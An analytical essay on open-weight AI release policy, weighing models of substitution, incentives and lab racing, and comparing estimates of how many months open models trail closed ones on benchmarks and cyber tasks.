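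Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the gap an "adaptation buffer". She distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, which have to cover only a few very large developers, from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability. She argues that because the cost of matching any fixed level keeps falling, a permanent ban on it would have to cover more and more people until it was both intrusive and useless. She would rather use the gap to strengthen defences, such as by preparing power grid operators for AI-assisted hacking and screening synthetic DNA orders. She supports modest efforts to lengthen the gap, and values the custom of releasing open equivalents months or years later.

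The lag between closed and open models is a less useful buffer when the frontier moves faster. Astral Codex Ten treats a six-month lead as time for well-behaved closed models to warn people about dangerous open ones and help them prepare. But if progress doubles in speed, six months contains as much change as a year did before. Defences still take as long to build, so the same lag can provide less adequate warning.

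In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Ben Brooks objects to deliberately keeping open models behind closed ones. He argues that this would leave everyone renting essential technology from a few firms because of speculative fears. He also reports that OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was less capable than the best closed models, including OpenAI's own GPT-5, which came out two days later. So part of the gap exists because developers chose it. We therefore can't infer from the past lag what would happen if a leading developer released the weights of its best model, which would make frontier capabilities available to everyone at once.

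### When another developer releases instead

Withholding a model may achieve little if a similar one appears soon afterwards. A day or two after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Alibaba announced Qwen 3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, and promised to release its weights. If Moonshot had kept K3 closed, people who wanted a very large open model might not have had to wait long for one, although Qwen 3.8 may well have been weaker. Lambert argues that if the United States banned large open models, another country would eventually train and release them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that adversaries can match frontier capabilities within months because AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium.

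This reduces the effect of any one release, including how far it spreads a capability. If a substitute would have arrived four months later, the release brought access forward by only four months. But the substitute may exist only because of the first release. Alibaba had previously kept its largest models closed, so its sudden policy change could have been a response to Moonshot. If it was, Qwen 3.8 can't be counted as what would have happened without K3, because K3 prompted its release.

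### Commey's model of who gets delayed

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) includes substitution in a mathematical model of social welfare. A laboratory already has an AI model that people could use for attack or defence. It can keep the model behind controlled access, give selected defenders a head start before a public release, release the weights with safeguards, or release them with hardly any. While the model is closed, defenders and sophisticated adversaries, such as hostile states, can look for a substitute. Opportunistic attackers mostly can't, and they become more numerous when access is free.

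The waiting time for a substitute is random, with a constant rate λ for each group and an average wait of 1/λ. If the laboratory releases immediately, the expected capability that a group gains by time t is

q × e^(−λt),

where q is how useful the model is to that group and e^(−λt) is the chance that the group would still have had no substitute. Commey's starting values give adversaries a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders 0.70, or average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After one year, 39% of adversaries and 50% of defenders would still have been waiting, so release helps the defenders more if the model is equally useful to both. Opportunistic attackers gain nearly the full benefit, which is the main cost of release.

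Commey compares the four policies at these starting values, and then across 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

| Policy | Welfare at starting values | Best policy in | Best policy in, with wider ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defenders first, then release | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights, few safeguards | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

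The percentages depend heavily on which assumptions Commey allowed, as the last column shows, and they are not probabilities. He chose the inputs for illustration because nobody has measured them. The conditions that favour each policy are more useful than the percentages. Controlled access does best when casual misuse would be severe and adversaries are slow to find substitutes. Faster substitution favours release only if defenders can turn access into working protection quickly enough.

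Commey assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, but also counts competitors' releases among the possible sources. The assumption fits those releases badly, because when another company publishes its weights, both groups get them on the same day. The more often substitutes come from such releases, the less reason there is to think that withholding delays defenders more than adversaries.

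Commey's model doesn't cover the speed of frontier progress. The laboratory has finished its AI model before the first decision, never builds another, and doesn't reinvest its profits. Commey contrasts this with the work of Mladenovic and colleagues, in which teams decide about openness while they are still racing. The results in his table are consistent with open releases either speeding up or delaying the next frontier model.

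## The case that open releases slow the frontier

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote in an X post about the model that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist", because in the end they "deter further AI capex" (capital expenditure, here the money that companies put into chips and data centres). Ball was surprised that people who call themselves accelerationists, and want AI to advance quickly, were so excited about open weights.

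Some readers took Ball to mean that open models slow AI down in every way. *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development* (Chizhik, 2026) reports that he replied by separating the speed of adoption from the speed of the frontier. In his view, open models spread AI about as quickly as closed ones do, but they seriously slow improvement in the best performance anyone can reach. A company that spends billions on a training run expects to earn the money back from customers who can't get anything as good elsewhere. If a free model soon matches whatever the company builds, the company has less reason to pay for the next run. The leader in the invented race would then reach 90 in spring or later instead of January.

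Ball had described the business side of this in June, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes. He wrote that developers earn back much of a frontier model's training cost in the first few months after release, before competitors appear and margins shrink. He was complaining about government delays, which use up some of those months. A free model of similar quality would also leave developers less time to earn back that cost.

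### Ball's employer and his critics

Ball leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team and used to advise the White House on AI, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI sells access to closed models, so free competitors could cost it money. Tim Sweeney, who runs the games company Epic, compared Ball to a taco company warning about the geopolitical risks of a new taco brand. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) complained more generally that self-interest on all sides had kept the debate about open models shallow.

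Ball's conflict of interest is a good reason to check his argument, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprinted the whole post on his blog thezvi in *On Kimi K3*, considers it typical of what Ball wrote before he joined OpenAI. OpenAI later signed an industry letter supporting open weights (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Lambert supports open models but wrote in Interconnects that Ball was right.

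Much of the anger had little to do with the speed of frontier progress. Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) describes officials and advisers attacking Ball's prediction that the Trump administration would scare companies away from Chinese models by creating regulatory risk. Ball answered that he was predicting this, not recommending it.

Ball thought a world dominated by open models might end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure. He wrote that while he was in government, many self-described accelerationists had lobbied him for a federal data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, where startups could train models at a subsidy and then give them away. But if a government did pay on that scale, open models would have changed who funds the frontier without necessarily slowing it. His prediction of public funding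 is therefore hard to reconcile with his prediction of slower progress, unless governments would spend less than private investors or spend it less well.

Neil Chilson, a former official at the US Federal Trade Commission, replied that using AI to solve problems is also a form of acceleration. This is a disagreement about what "acceleration" means, since Ball had already granted that open models help adoption. Krish Ray, a developer, came closer to contradicting Ball by suggesting that wide distribution might be the most effective way to speed progress. That could be true of frontier progress if enough new users go on to improve AI itself. Ball conceded the point for the short term but maintained that, in the long term, somebody has to pay for the training.

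### Free copying and the reward for invention

The argument is much older than AI. Bostrom made it in his 2017 paper on openness, drawing on the economists Joseph Schumpeter and Kenneth Arrow. Schumpeter thought that companies innovate for the profits they can make before others copy them. Arrow pointed out that information is expensive to produce and almost free to reproduce. Once an invention exists, society does best if everybody can use it for free, but inventors who expect this may not invent. Greenblatt mentioned the argument in passing when he suggested that lost revenue could slow the biggest companies.

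Suppose a new model would cost $600 million to train and would be worth $1 billion to its users. If the developer can charge for access for a year, it collects $800 million and makes a profit. If a free equivalent appears after six months, it collects only $400 million and loses $200 million. A developer that expects this won't train the model, even though the model would be worth more than it costs.

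Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, argues that Ball contradicts himself by claiming both that the frontier is valuable and that open weights will destroy the investment needed to reach it. On Stout's account, if customers keep paying for the most advanced models, free substitutes are little threat to investment, and if customers switch, they have decided that the extra quality isn't worth the price.

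In the example, however, both things are true. The customers stop paying because they can get the same thing for nothing, and we can't infer from that whether the model was worth $600 million. Stout's reply is also consistent with the outcome Ball predicts. If customers switch, the leader has less to invest, whether we call that competition or communism.

Stout's better point is about Linux, a free operating system. It does many of the things that Windows and macOS do, but instead of ending investment, it became the basis for Android and much of the cloud computing business. Companies paid for work on it because they sold something else. Mowshowitz accepts the comparison with Android but presumes that the returns wouldn't justify the current level of spending on AI. Linux also grew out of many small contributions, while the developer of a frontier model has to pay for an enormous training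 run before it knows how good the model will be. Amazon only needs Ergo to be good enough to attract customers to its cloud, so it is not obvious that Amazon, or any company in its position, would pay for the most expensive training run in the world and then give away the result.

### What a closed lab earns by upgrading

In the 2024 LessWrong post mentioned earlier, jessicata turned the incentive argument into a small pricing model. One company sells a closed AI model to n identical customers, and serving them costs nothing. Let f(x) be the value, in dollars per day, that a customer gets from a model that cost x to train. If the best open model cost x and the closed one cost y, each customer will pay up to

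f(y) − f(x)

per day, because they could use the open model for free. Over m days the company earns nm(f(y) − f(x)). A better open model raises f(x), so it lowers the company's revenue. It also makes a company that has never trained a model less likely to start.

But the frontier usually advances because a company that already has a good model decides to build a better one. Suppose the better one would cost z. The extra revenue is what the company would earn with the new model minus what it would earn with the old:

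nm(f(z) − f(x)) − nm(f(y) − f(x)) = nm(f(z) − f(y)).

The open model reduces the company's profit by the same amount whether the company sells the new model or the old one, so it doesn't change how much the company gains by upgrading.

This is no longer true if the open model is about to overtake the company's current closed model. For example, suppose that over ten days a single customer values the open model at 10 a day, the current closed model at 20, and the upgrade at 30. At first the company can charge the difference in value between its model and the open one, which is 10 a day for the current model or 20 a day for the upgrade.

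| What the open model does | Revenue without upgrade | Revenue with upgrade | Upgrade adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Reaches 15 after five days | 75 | 175 | 100 |
| Reaches 25 after five days | 50 | 125 | 75 |

In the last row, a company that keeps its old model earns 10 a day for five days and then nothing, because the free model is better. If it upgrades, it earns 20 a day for five days and 5 a day after that. The upgrade still pays for itself if it costs 70, but not if it costs 80.

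So in this model, the open models a leading company expects discourage it more than the ones people can already download. Kimi K3 was still behind the best closed models, so if its release made OpenAI or Anthropic less willing to invest, it must have done so mainly by changing their view, or their investors' view, of how good the next few open models would be and how soon they would arrive. A credible announcement could have the same effect before any release.

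jessicata concluded that better open models either reduce the incentive to race or leave it alone, and listed a number of things the model leaves out. One of them is that open models can make closed ones cheaper to train. If the company in the last row could use published weights or methods to bring the cost of its upgrade down from 80 to 60, the upgrade would be worth building again. The model also has only one closed company in it. Two closed companies with equally good models would undercut each other until the price approached zero, unless each was better at something, such as programming or writing. jessicata took this to mean that competition would weaken the incentive to train even further.

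### When an open model makes upgrading more attractive

That last step is doubtful. Competition reduces what a company earns from a new product, but it can reduce what the company earns from its old product by more. In work on competition and innovation, the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues argue that companies sometimes innovate to escape competitors who have made their existing products unprofitable.

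Suppose a company's present model earns 10 a day and a replacement would earn 12. Upgrading adds only 2 a day, so the company has little reason to hurry. Then somebody releases an open model as good as the present one, and the company loses the 10 a day. It is worse off than before, but if customers would still pay 12 for the replacement, upgrading now adds 12 a day, six times as much as it did before the release.

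Under jessicata's pricing rule this couldn't happen. Customers would pay only for the improvement over the free model, so the replacement would earn 2 a day and upgrading would still add 2. The replacement would still earn its full 12 only if some customers care about having the best model available. A trading firm, for example, might pay 10 a day for a model that gives it an edge over other traders, nothing for the same model once they all have it, and 12 for the next one.

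The effect on progress therefore depends on whether the open model takes more from the old closed model or from its replacement. If it takes all 10 from the old one and 6 from the replacement, upgrading adds 6 instead of 2, and the release speeds up progress. In the last row of the table above, the open model takes 50 from the old model and 75 from the upgrade, so the release slows progress. It is hard to say in general which case is more realistic. Many customers want a routine job done adequately and would happily use the free model. But a new closed model that can do a week of programming unaided may lose few customers to an open one that can't stay on track for more than a day.

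Aghion and colleagues also found that the effect of competition on innovation depends on a company's position. Companies that are level with their competitors gain the most by pulling ahead. A company that is behind may give up, because competition has made catching up less profitable. In data on British firms, innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell. If AI developers behave the same way, a strong open release might cause the leader to speed up and a weaker closed developer to give up. The frontier would then move faster even though fewer companies were close to it.

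The window that Ball described in June can produce a similar rise and fall. If a closed model costs $3 billion to train and earns $1 billion a month until an open equivalent appears, and nothing afterward, the company makes a profit of $3 billion when the lag is six months. With a lag of four months, the profit falls to $1 billion. The model is still worth training, but the company now wants a successor ready two months sooner. With a lag of two months, the company loses $1 billion and has no reason to train the model. Open releases could therefore speed up the leading company for years before they began to slow it down.

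Another reply to jessicata's post described a closed developer that would rather not advance the frontier but has to sell something better than the free alternative. It stays slightly ahead of the best open model, so every open release makes it advance. jessicata agreed that this could happen, but only if a small lead is worth proportionally more to the company than a large one. If each extra step ahead of the open model brought the same revenue and the same regret about advancing the frontier, the regret would have the same effect as lower revenue, and the post's original conclusion would still hold.

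### Paying for the next training run

A company may have good reason to upgrade but lack the money. In the second row of the table, the open model's improvement to 15 costs the company 25 whether it upgrades or not. The loss doesn't change its incentive to upgrade, but if the company was counting on that 25 to buy chips, it has to find the money elsewhere.

Lambert agrees with Ball mostly for financial reasons. He expects strong open models to cut closed labs' margins severely, leaving them less profit to put into future models. He also expects investors to see less long-run value in the labs and so be less generous in future funding rounds. He thinks both effects will delay the most transformative AI, though he still expects OpenAI and Anthropic to be among the world's most valuable companies. He welcomes the delay because it gives people more time to deal with new capabilities.

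The technology analyst Ben Thompson disagrees that cheap AI will leave labs short of money. In Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, he points out that published weights save people the cost of research but not the cost of running the model. At launch, Kimi K3 cost $15 per million output tokens (the fragments of text a model writes), half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But it reportedly needed many more tokens to reach the same answer, which could cancel out the saving.

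Thompson argues that some suppliers would do well even if AI became a true commodity. In his example, three suppliers can each produce 10 units, at costs of $10, $15 and $20 a unit, respectively, and buyers want 25 units at $20. The two cheaper suppliers can supply only 20 units, so the price has to be $20 for the third to produce. The cheapest supplier then makes a profit of $100 and the next cheapest makes $50, while the most expensive makes nothing and eventually goes bankrupt if it has debts or research to pay for. Thompson believes OpenAI and Anthropic probably have among the lowest costs for frontier-quality work, because they serve so many customers and use their best models to make the service more efficient. They could charge less, sell far more, and learn from the extra use.

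This is a good argument that the leading labs will survive, but a weaker one that they will spend as much on new models. In a commodity market the price depends on the cost of serving customers, and no supplier can raise it to cover research. Suppose a cloud company in Thompson's example started serving an open model for $12 a unit, in any quantity. The price would fall to about $12, and the cheapest supplier's profit on its 10 units would drop from $100 to $20. That supplier would have to sell five times as much to have the same amount left for research.

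Thompson expects it to sell that much more. He thinks the market for running models will grow much faster than the cost of training them, because AI agents now use so many tokens. He also says his commodity analysis didn't yet apply in July 2026, because a chip shortage was keeping everyone's prices high. So he disagrees with Ball and Lambert about whether demand will outgrow training costs. If it does, open models can reduce the labs' margins without delaying the next model by much. If training costs keep pace with demand, thin margins become a serious problem for whoever funds frontier models.

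Mowshowitz argues that open releases lower the financial reward for innovation but also let everyone build on everyone else's work, which he believes has been an important source of progress in the past. He thinks the lower reward would probably outweigh this benefit if developers had to open their frontier models, but he doesn't say the same of the present situation, in which only some companies open their models.

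### Gan's model of labs that publish everything

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a different reason why openness could slow the frontier. In its model, several labs race from AI that can automate programming work in machine learning to AI that beats human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its compute to devote to making its AI more capable. Devoting more gets it to that goal sooner but increases the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out all the labs. If there is no catastrophe, each lab ends up with a business of some value, and one of them also wins a commercial prize. A head start improves a lab's chance of winning the prize. With three labs, a one-year lead over two rivals who are level with each other raises that chance from 33% to 55%.

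Slowing down by a month gives safety research more time, which in this model usually lowers the total risk. A racing lab accepts the delay only if the risk falls by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r is what a lab loses each month simply by waiting, κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. Gan uses three labs, with r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at a half. The threshold is then 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3%. These percentages measure cumulative hazard, a running total of risk that is close to the probability of catastrophe as long as it is small.

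If a common rule sets the same pace for all the labs, the threshold is only 0.25%. The rule delays every lab equally, so no lab's chance of winning the prize changes. The threshold also reflects all the risk, whereas a racing lab considers only the third that comes from its own research. Each racing lab would refuse a month's delay that lowered the hazard by 5%, although all three would be much better off if they all accepted it. At these settings, the labs finish in 18 months if they race and in 69 months under the common rule.

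Now suppose every lab publishes every finding immediately. No lab can get ahead, so speed doesn't affect who wins the prize. The labs also start to account for the full risk. A lab that speeds up while working separately gets the whole benefit of arriving sooner but adds only its own third of the hazard. If the labs share everything, the same extra effort brings their common arrival date forward by only a third as much, so the benefit is again in proportion to the hazard. The threshold drops to 0.25%, the same as under a common rule, without anyone having to enforce a speed limit.

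Ball and Gan both predict that openness slows the frontier, but for different reasons. Ball expects labs to slow down because there is less money to be made. In Gan's model, the prize is as large as before, but labs slow down because moving faster no longer helps them win it. Gan leaves out customer revenue, so we can't use the model to judge whether Ball is right about investment.

Adding labs has the opposite effect to sharing findings:

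| Labs | Risk reduction needed to accept a month's delay | Compute spent on capability research |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.0% | 11% |
| Three | 8.3% | 50% |
| Four | 10.6% | 95% (the maximum) |

Each additional lab is another rival for the prize and reduces the share of the total risk that each lab considers its own. For this table, Gan holds the total risk constant regardless of the number of labs, provided they all do the same amount of research. If each new lab instead adds its own risk, Gan's formula gives a threshold of about 8.0% for four labs, slightly lower than for three. The labs may then slow down a little as more join, although the total risk still rises.

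These numbers are all inputs to a scenario or results calculated from those inputs, and Gan doesn't offer them as estimates of how real labs behave. The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose κ so that three racing labs would put half their compute into research. With a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the racing threshold is 1.7%, still about seven times the threshold under a common rule. It is therefore more believable that there is a gap between the two thresholds than that the gap is any particular size.

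Today's open-weight releases differ greatly from what Gan describes. Releasing weights alone doesn't share everything a lab has learned, and the leading developers publish the least. If only the followers publish, the leader can use their findings while keeping its own private, so it can still get ahead and still has a reason to hurry.

Delaying publication also weakens the result. If labs published everything after four months, one of them could still build a four-month lead. By Gan's formula, this would raise its chance of winning from 33% to 40%, so part of the reward for speed would remain.

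An open release may also bring in a new competitor. If it helps a fourth lab join three others that keep their findings secret, the threshold rises from 8.3% to 10.6% in the main version of the model, and the labs speed up. So partial openness could speed up the race even if complete openness would slow it down. Gan also notes that published findings reach foreign rivals, an effect the model leaves out. Even if a law made every American lab publish at once, those labs could still be racing foreign companies that read their findings and published none of their own.

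## How far open models trail closed ones, and what the gap can show

All three views depend on how closely open models follow closed ones. Ball's argument holds only if a free equivalent appears while the leader is still earning back its costs. The racing argument requires rivals close enough to worry the leader, and the diffusion argument requires open models to stay behind. Recent estimates of the lag range from two to ten months. Most of that spread comes from what people chose to measure, and even a perfect estimate wouldn't settle whether open releases speed up frontier progress.

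### Two dates and a subtraction

The lag at a given test score is the time between the first closed model reaching it and the first open model reaching it. OpenAI's o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek-R1 reached several of the same scores on 20 January 2025, so the lag at those scores was 130 days.

This calculation measures the age of the closed model that an open model has just matched. People who have to prepare for a new capability usually want to know how long an open model will take to match today's best closed model, which nobody can measure until it happens. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Progress Index with 368 points and the best open model had 337. No open model had yet reached the scores in between, so the calculation leaves them out. If the newest closed advances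 are harder to reproduce than older ones, the calculation won't show it until an open model matches them.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking tasks. But AISI warned that this gap didn't predict whether open models would repeat the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April.

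In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, an open model from Z.AI, could build complete cyber exploits without human help. Anthropic, where they work, had announced the same kind of ability in Mythos Preview about five months earlier, so the forward-looking lag for having this ability at all was five months or less. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry instead compared how capable the models were on an index of several cyber tests, and placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months before.

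The lag also grows by one day each day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although the model hadn't changed. For 12 of the first 64 days, Moonshot was already selling access to the model but hadn't released the weights.

Kimi K3 was 95 days behind closed models on its release in July, and K3.1 Pro followed 100 days later. If no better open model had come out in between, the lag would have grown to 195 days and then dropped to 64 when K3.1 Pro was released. Someone could truthfully give the lag over those 100 days as three months (at K3's release), nearly five (on average) or more than six (just before K3.1 Pro).

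### The main estimates

The research group Epoch AI measures the gap with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the last date when the best closed model was not clearly better. Open models trailed by an average of 8 points on the index and by the four months mentioned earlier. For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI had found an average gap of about 7 points and three months.

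Raschka measures the lag on the day the weights come out and counts only closed models that the public could use. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Amazon's Ergo 175. Small differences in score can produce large differences in days because the public frontier advances in steps. Ergo is only 14 points below K3.1 Pro on the index, but its score falls on an earlier step, so it trails the frontier by nearly twice as long.

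A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks measured how long open models took to cross score thresholds, usually set every five percentage points, after a closed model had. Eight of the benchmarks are private, meaning their owners keep the questions secret, and nine are public. Based on about 110 crossings, it found that open models were eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six months behind on public ones. On both kinds of test, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

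Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, report the opposite trend. They think no single set of tests works for the whole period, because developers train towards a test until everyone does well on it and it stops being informative. So they divide the period into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents), choose tests for each, and measure how long open models took to match the era's first closed model. Catching up took 8.5 months in the reasoning era and 4.8 months in the agent era, when Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5. They conclude that the catch-up time has halved with each era.

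That conclusion rests on three eras, and the latest catch-up time depends on which closed model it is measured from. GPT-5.2 came out 17 days after Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the same tests. Open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2, so by that measure the catch-up time fell by less than a third.

AISI tested models' cybersecurity skills on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran simulated attacks on whole networks. One, a 32-step attack on a company with about 20 machines, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in that attack as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. AISI regards this as weaker evidence, because it has few such simulations and can't tell whether a model got stuck for lack of hacking skill or lack of persistence. Through most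 of 2025, AISI had estimated the gap at six to ten months.

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged the same GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. That doesn't contradict AISI, because a model can be only a few months behind the leader and still be much weaker if the leader has just made a big jump.

A single model's lag also varies by field. The Decoder reports a joint test by the British and American institutes in which Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at writing exploits for known flaws in the Chrome browser. The same model was about three months behind on Raschka's broad index.

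| Estimate | Measured on | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Progress Index, on release day | 2 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro) to 6 months (Ergo) |
| Epoch AI | Capabilities Index, average for early 2026 | 4 months |
| 17-benchmark comparison | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| 17-benchmark comparison | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Agent tests | 5 to 6 months |
| AISI | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
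| Barry | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, reports that open models trail closed ones by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. It also reports that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year, a lag that matters more for access than for competition.

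### Why the numbers disagree

The difference between public and private tests is the largest in the table. Developers can train on the questions of a public test, or on practice tasks that closely resemble them, and open-weight developers appear to do this more than closed ones. In *Import AI 465*, Clark suspected that Kimi K3 had been tuned towards benchmarks because it seemed brittle. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the 17-benchmark comparison and Epoch AI both suggest the same pattern.

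Even private tests can be exposed to the labs being tested. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath, a private mathematics test, and the makers of the ARC puzzles test closed models by sending the puzzles through the labs' own services. If either kind of exposure helped closed models cross the thresholds earlier, it lengthened the measured gap. The gap on uncontaminated tests could therefore be somewhat shorter than eight to ten months.

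Open models may lag closed ones by longer on ordinary paid work than on any test, because closed labs have more business customers to learn from and perhaps less need to impress with benchmark scores. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 may beat Claude Fable 5 on their own set of agent tests. They still prefer Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic's software around the model is better, though this is only one firm's preference.

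Hosting can make open models look worse than they are. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run the weights through another company instead of the developer's own service. Bugs in that company's set-up can slightly degrade the answers and are hard to spot, which probably accounts for some of the extra lag on private tests. AISI also used outside hosts and made no special effort to get the best performance from open models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. It gave every model the same number of tokens, but a full simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, so the open model could have run for longer on an equal budget.

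The measured lag depends as much on the rule for deciding when one model has "matched" another as on the choice of test. Epoch AI repeatedly redraws its benchmark results at random and recalculates the index to estimate how much luck may have affected each score. It counts an open model as having caught up if that model beats the closed one in at least 5% of these redraws. Requiring the open model to have the higher score outright would raise the average lag from four months to six.

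Kimi K2.6 shows why the rule matters so much. It scored 151.6 in April 2026, with a margin of error from 148 to 159. GPT-5 had scored 150 the previous August, and Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November. By score alone, K2.6 had passed GPT-5 but not Gemini 3 Pro, though given the margin of error it could have been level with either.

Two analysts can even start from the same closed model and get very different lags. Raschka counts 130 days from the release of o1-preview to DeepSeek-R1. On the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, R1 still scored 12 points below o1-preview, and open models only closed the gap with an updated R1 in May 2025, so they put the lag at 8.5 months. Similarly, Raschka counts 71 days from GPT-4o to Llama 3.1, but on Cloutier and colleagues' tests no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3, seven months after GPT-4o's release. Raschka's chart also begins in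 the month GPT-4o was released, so it couldn't show Llama 3.1 matching an earlier closed model.

Which model crosses a threshold first also depends partly on luck. Most benchmarks cover more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances of an unusually good early result. The 17-benchmark comparison was meant to exclude crossings where an untested model would probably have reached the threshold first, but deciding which to exclude required judgement.

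None of these estimates include models that closed labs keep to themselves. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model. They estimate that Anthropic finished training Mythos about 114 days before the public got Claude Fable 5. Ergo matched Fable 5 after 175 days, so adding the 114 days would put Ergo more than nine months behind the point when Anthropic finished training Mythos. Amazon must have had Ergo in-house for a while too, so the gap between what the two companies had privately would be smaller, but nobody outside them knows by how much.

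The private frontier is what matters for judging the speed of progress, and outsiders see little of it. The testing organisation METR based its conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) partly on internal evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

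### What a month of lag is worth

The same lag is a bigger disadvantage when the frontier moves faster, and METR's measure of progress, the time horizon, can be used to quantify this. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR times people on a range of tasks, has the model try the same tasks, and fits a curve to show how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

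In March 2025, METR put the best models' horizon at around 50 minutes and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds a doubling time of about 3.6 months, with horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

If the horizon doubles every D months, the leader's horizon is longer than that of a model L months behind by a factor of

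2^(L/D).

| Lag | Factor when doubling takes 7 months | Factor when doubling takes 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.35 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 9 months | 2.4 | 5.7 |

At the older pace, a model three months behind could do a 45-minute task when the leader could do a one-hour task. At the present pace, a model three months behind can do a task of about 15 hours when the leader can do one of 27 hours. A three-month lag now leaves a follower proportionally as far behind as a lag of almost six months did before.

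Disagreements about the lag matter more for the same reason, since a few months can separate a close competitor from a much weaker model. If open models are nine months behind, as the private tests suggest, they would manage tasks of less than five hours, about a third as long as those a model three months behind can do.

These factors rest on the assumption that open models trail by as many months on METR's tasks as on other tests, but they may trail by more. A Kimi K2 model from November 2025 had a time horizon of just under an hour, roughly the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had come out that February.

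The horizons are uncertain. Understanding AI reported that David Rein of METR called an early 2026 measurement of Claude Opus 4.6 "extremely noisy". The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it difficult to set an upper limit on its ability. METR has since added harder tasks, but they also make its newest figures less directly comparable with those from 2025.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolated horizons are a poor guide to real work. He compared them with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Such an error wouldn't affect the factors above if it inflated the leader's and the follower's horizons equally. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than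 the extrapolations implied. If he is right, each month of lag sets a follower back less in practice than the last column of the table suggests.

### The same lag at different speeds

A short lag doesn't show that open releases are driving the frontier, and a steady lag doesn't show that they have no effect. For example, a frontier that stands at 80 points might gain 10 points a year if followers kept their weights private. If followers released their weights, the releases might speed the frontier up to 15 points a year or slow it to 6. The best follower could stay four months behind in all three cases.

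| World | Frontier after a year | Best follower after a year | Lag | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases slow the frontier | 86 | 84 | 4 months | 2.0 |
| No releases | 90 | 86.7 | 4 months | 3.3 |
| Releases speed the frontier | 95 | 90 | 4 months | 5.0 |

The lag is the same in all three worlds, so someone who looked only at the lag couldn't tell which world they were in. Yet releases have a large effect in two of the three. In the fast world, the follower ends the year where the leader would have been without any releases.

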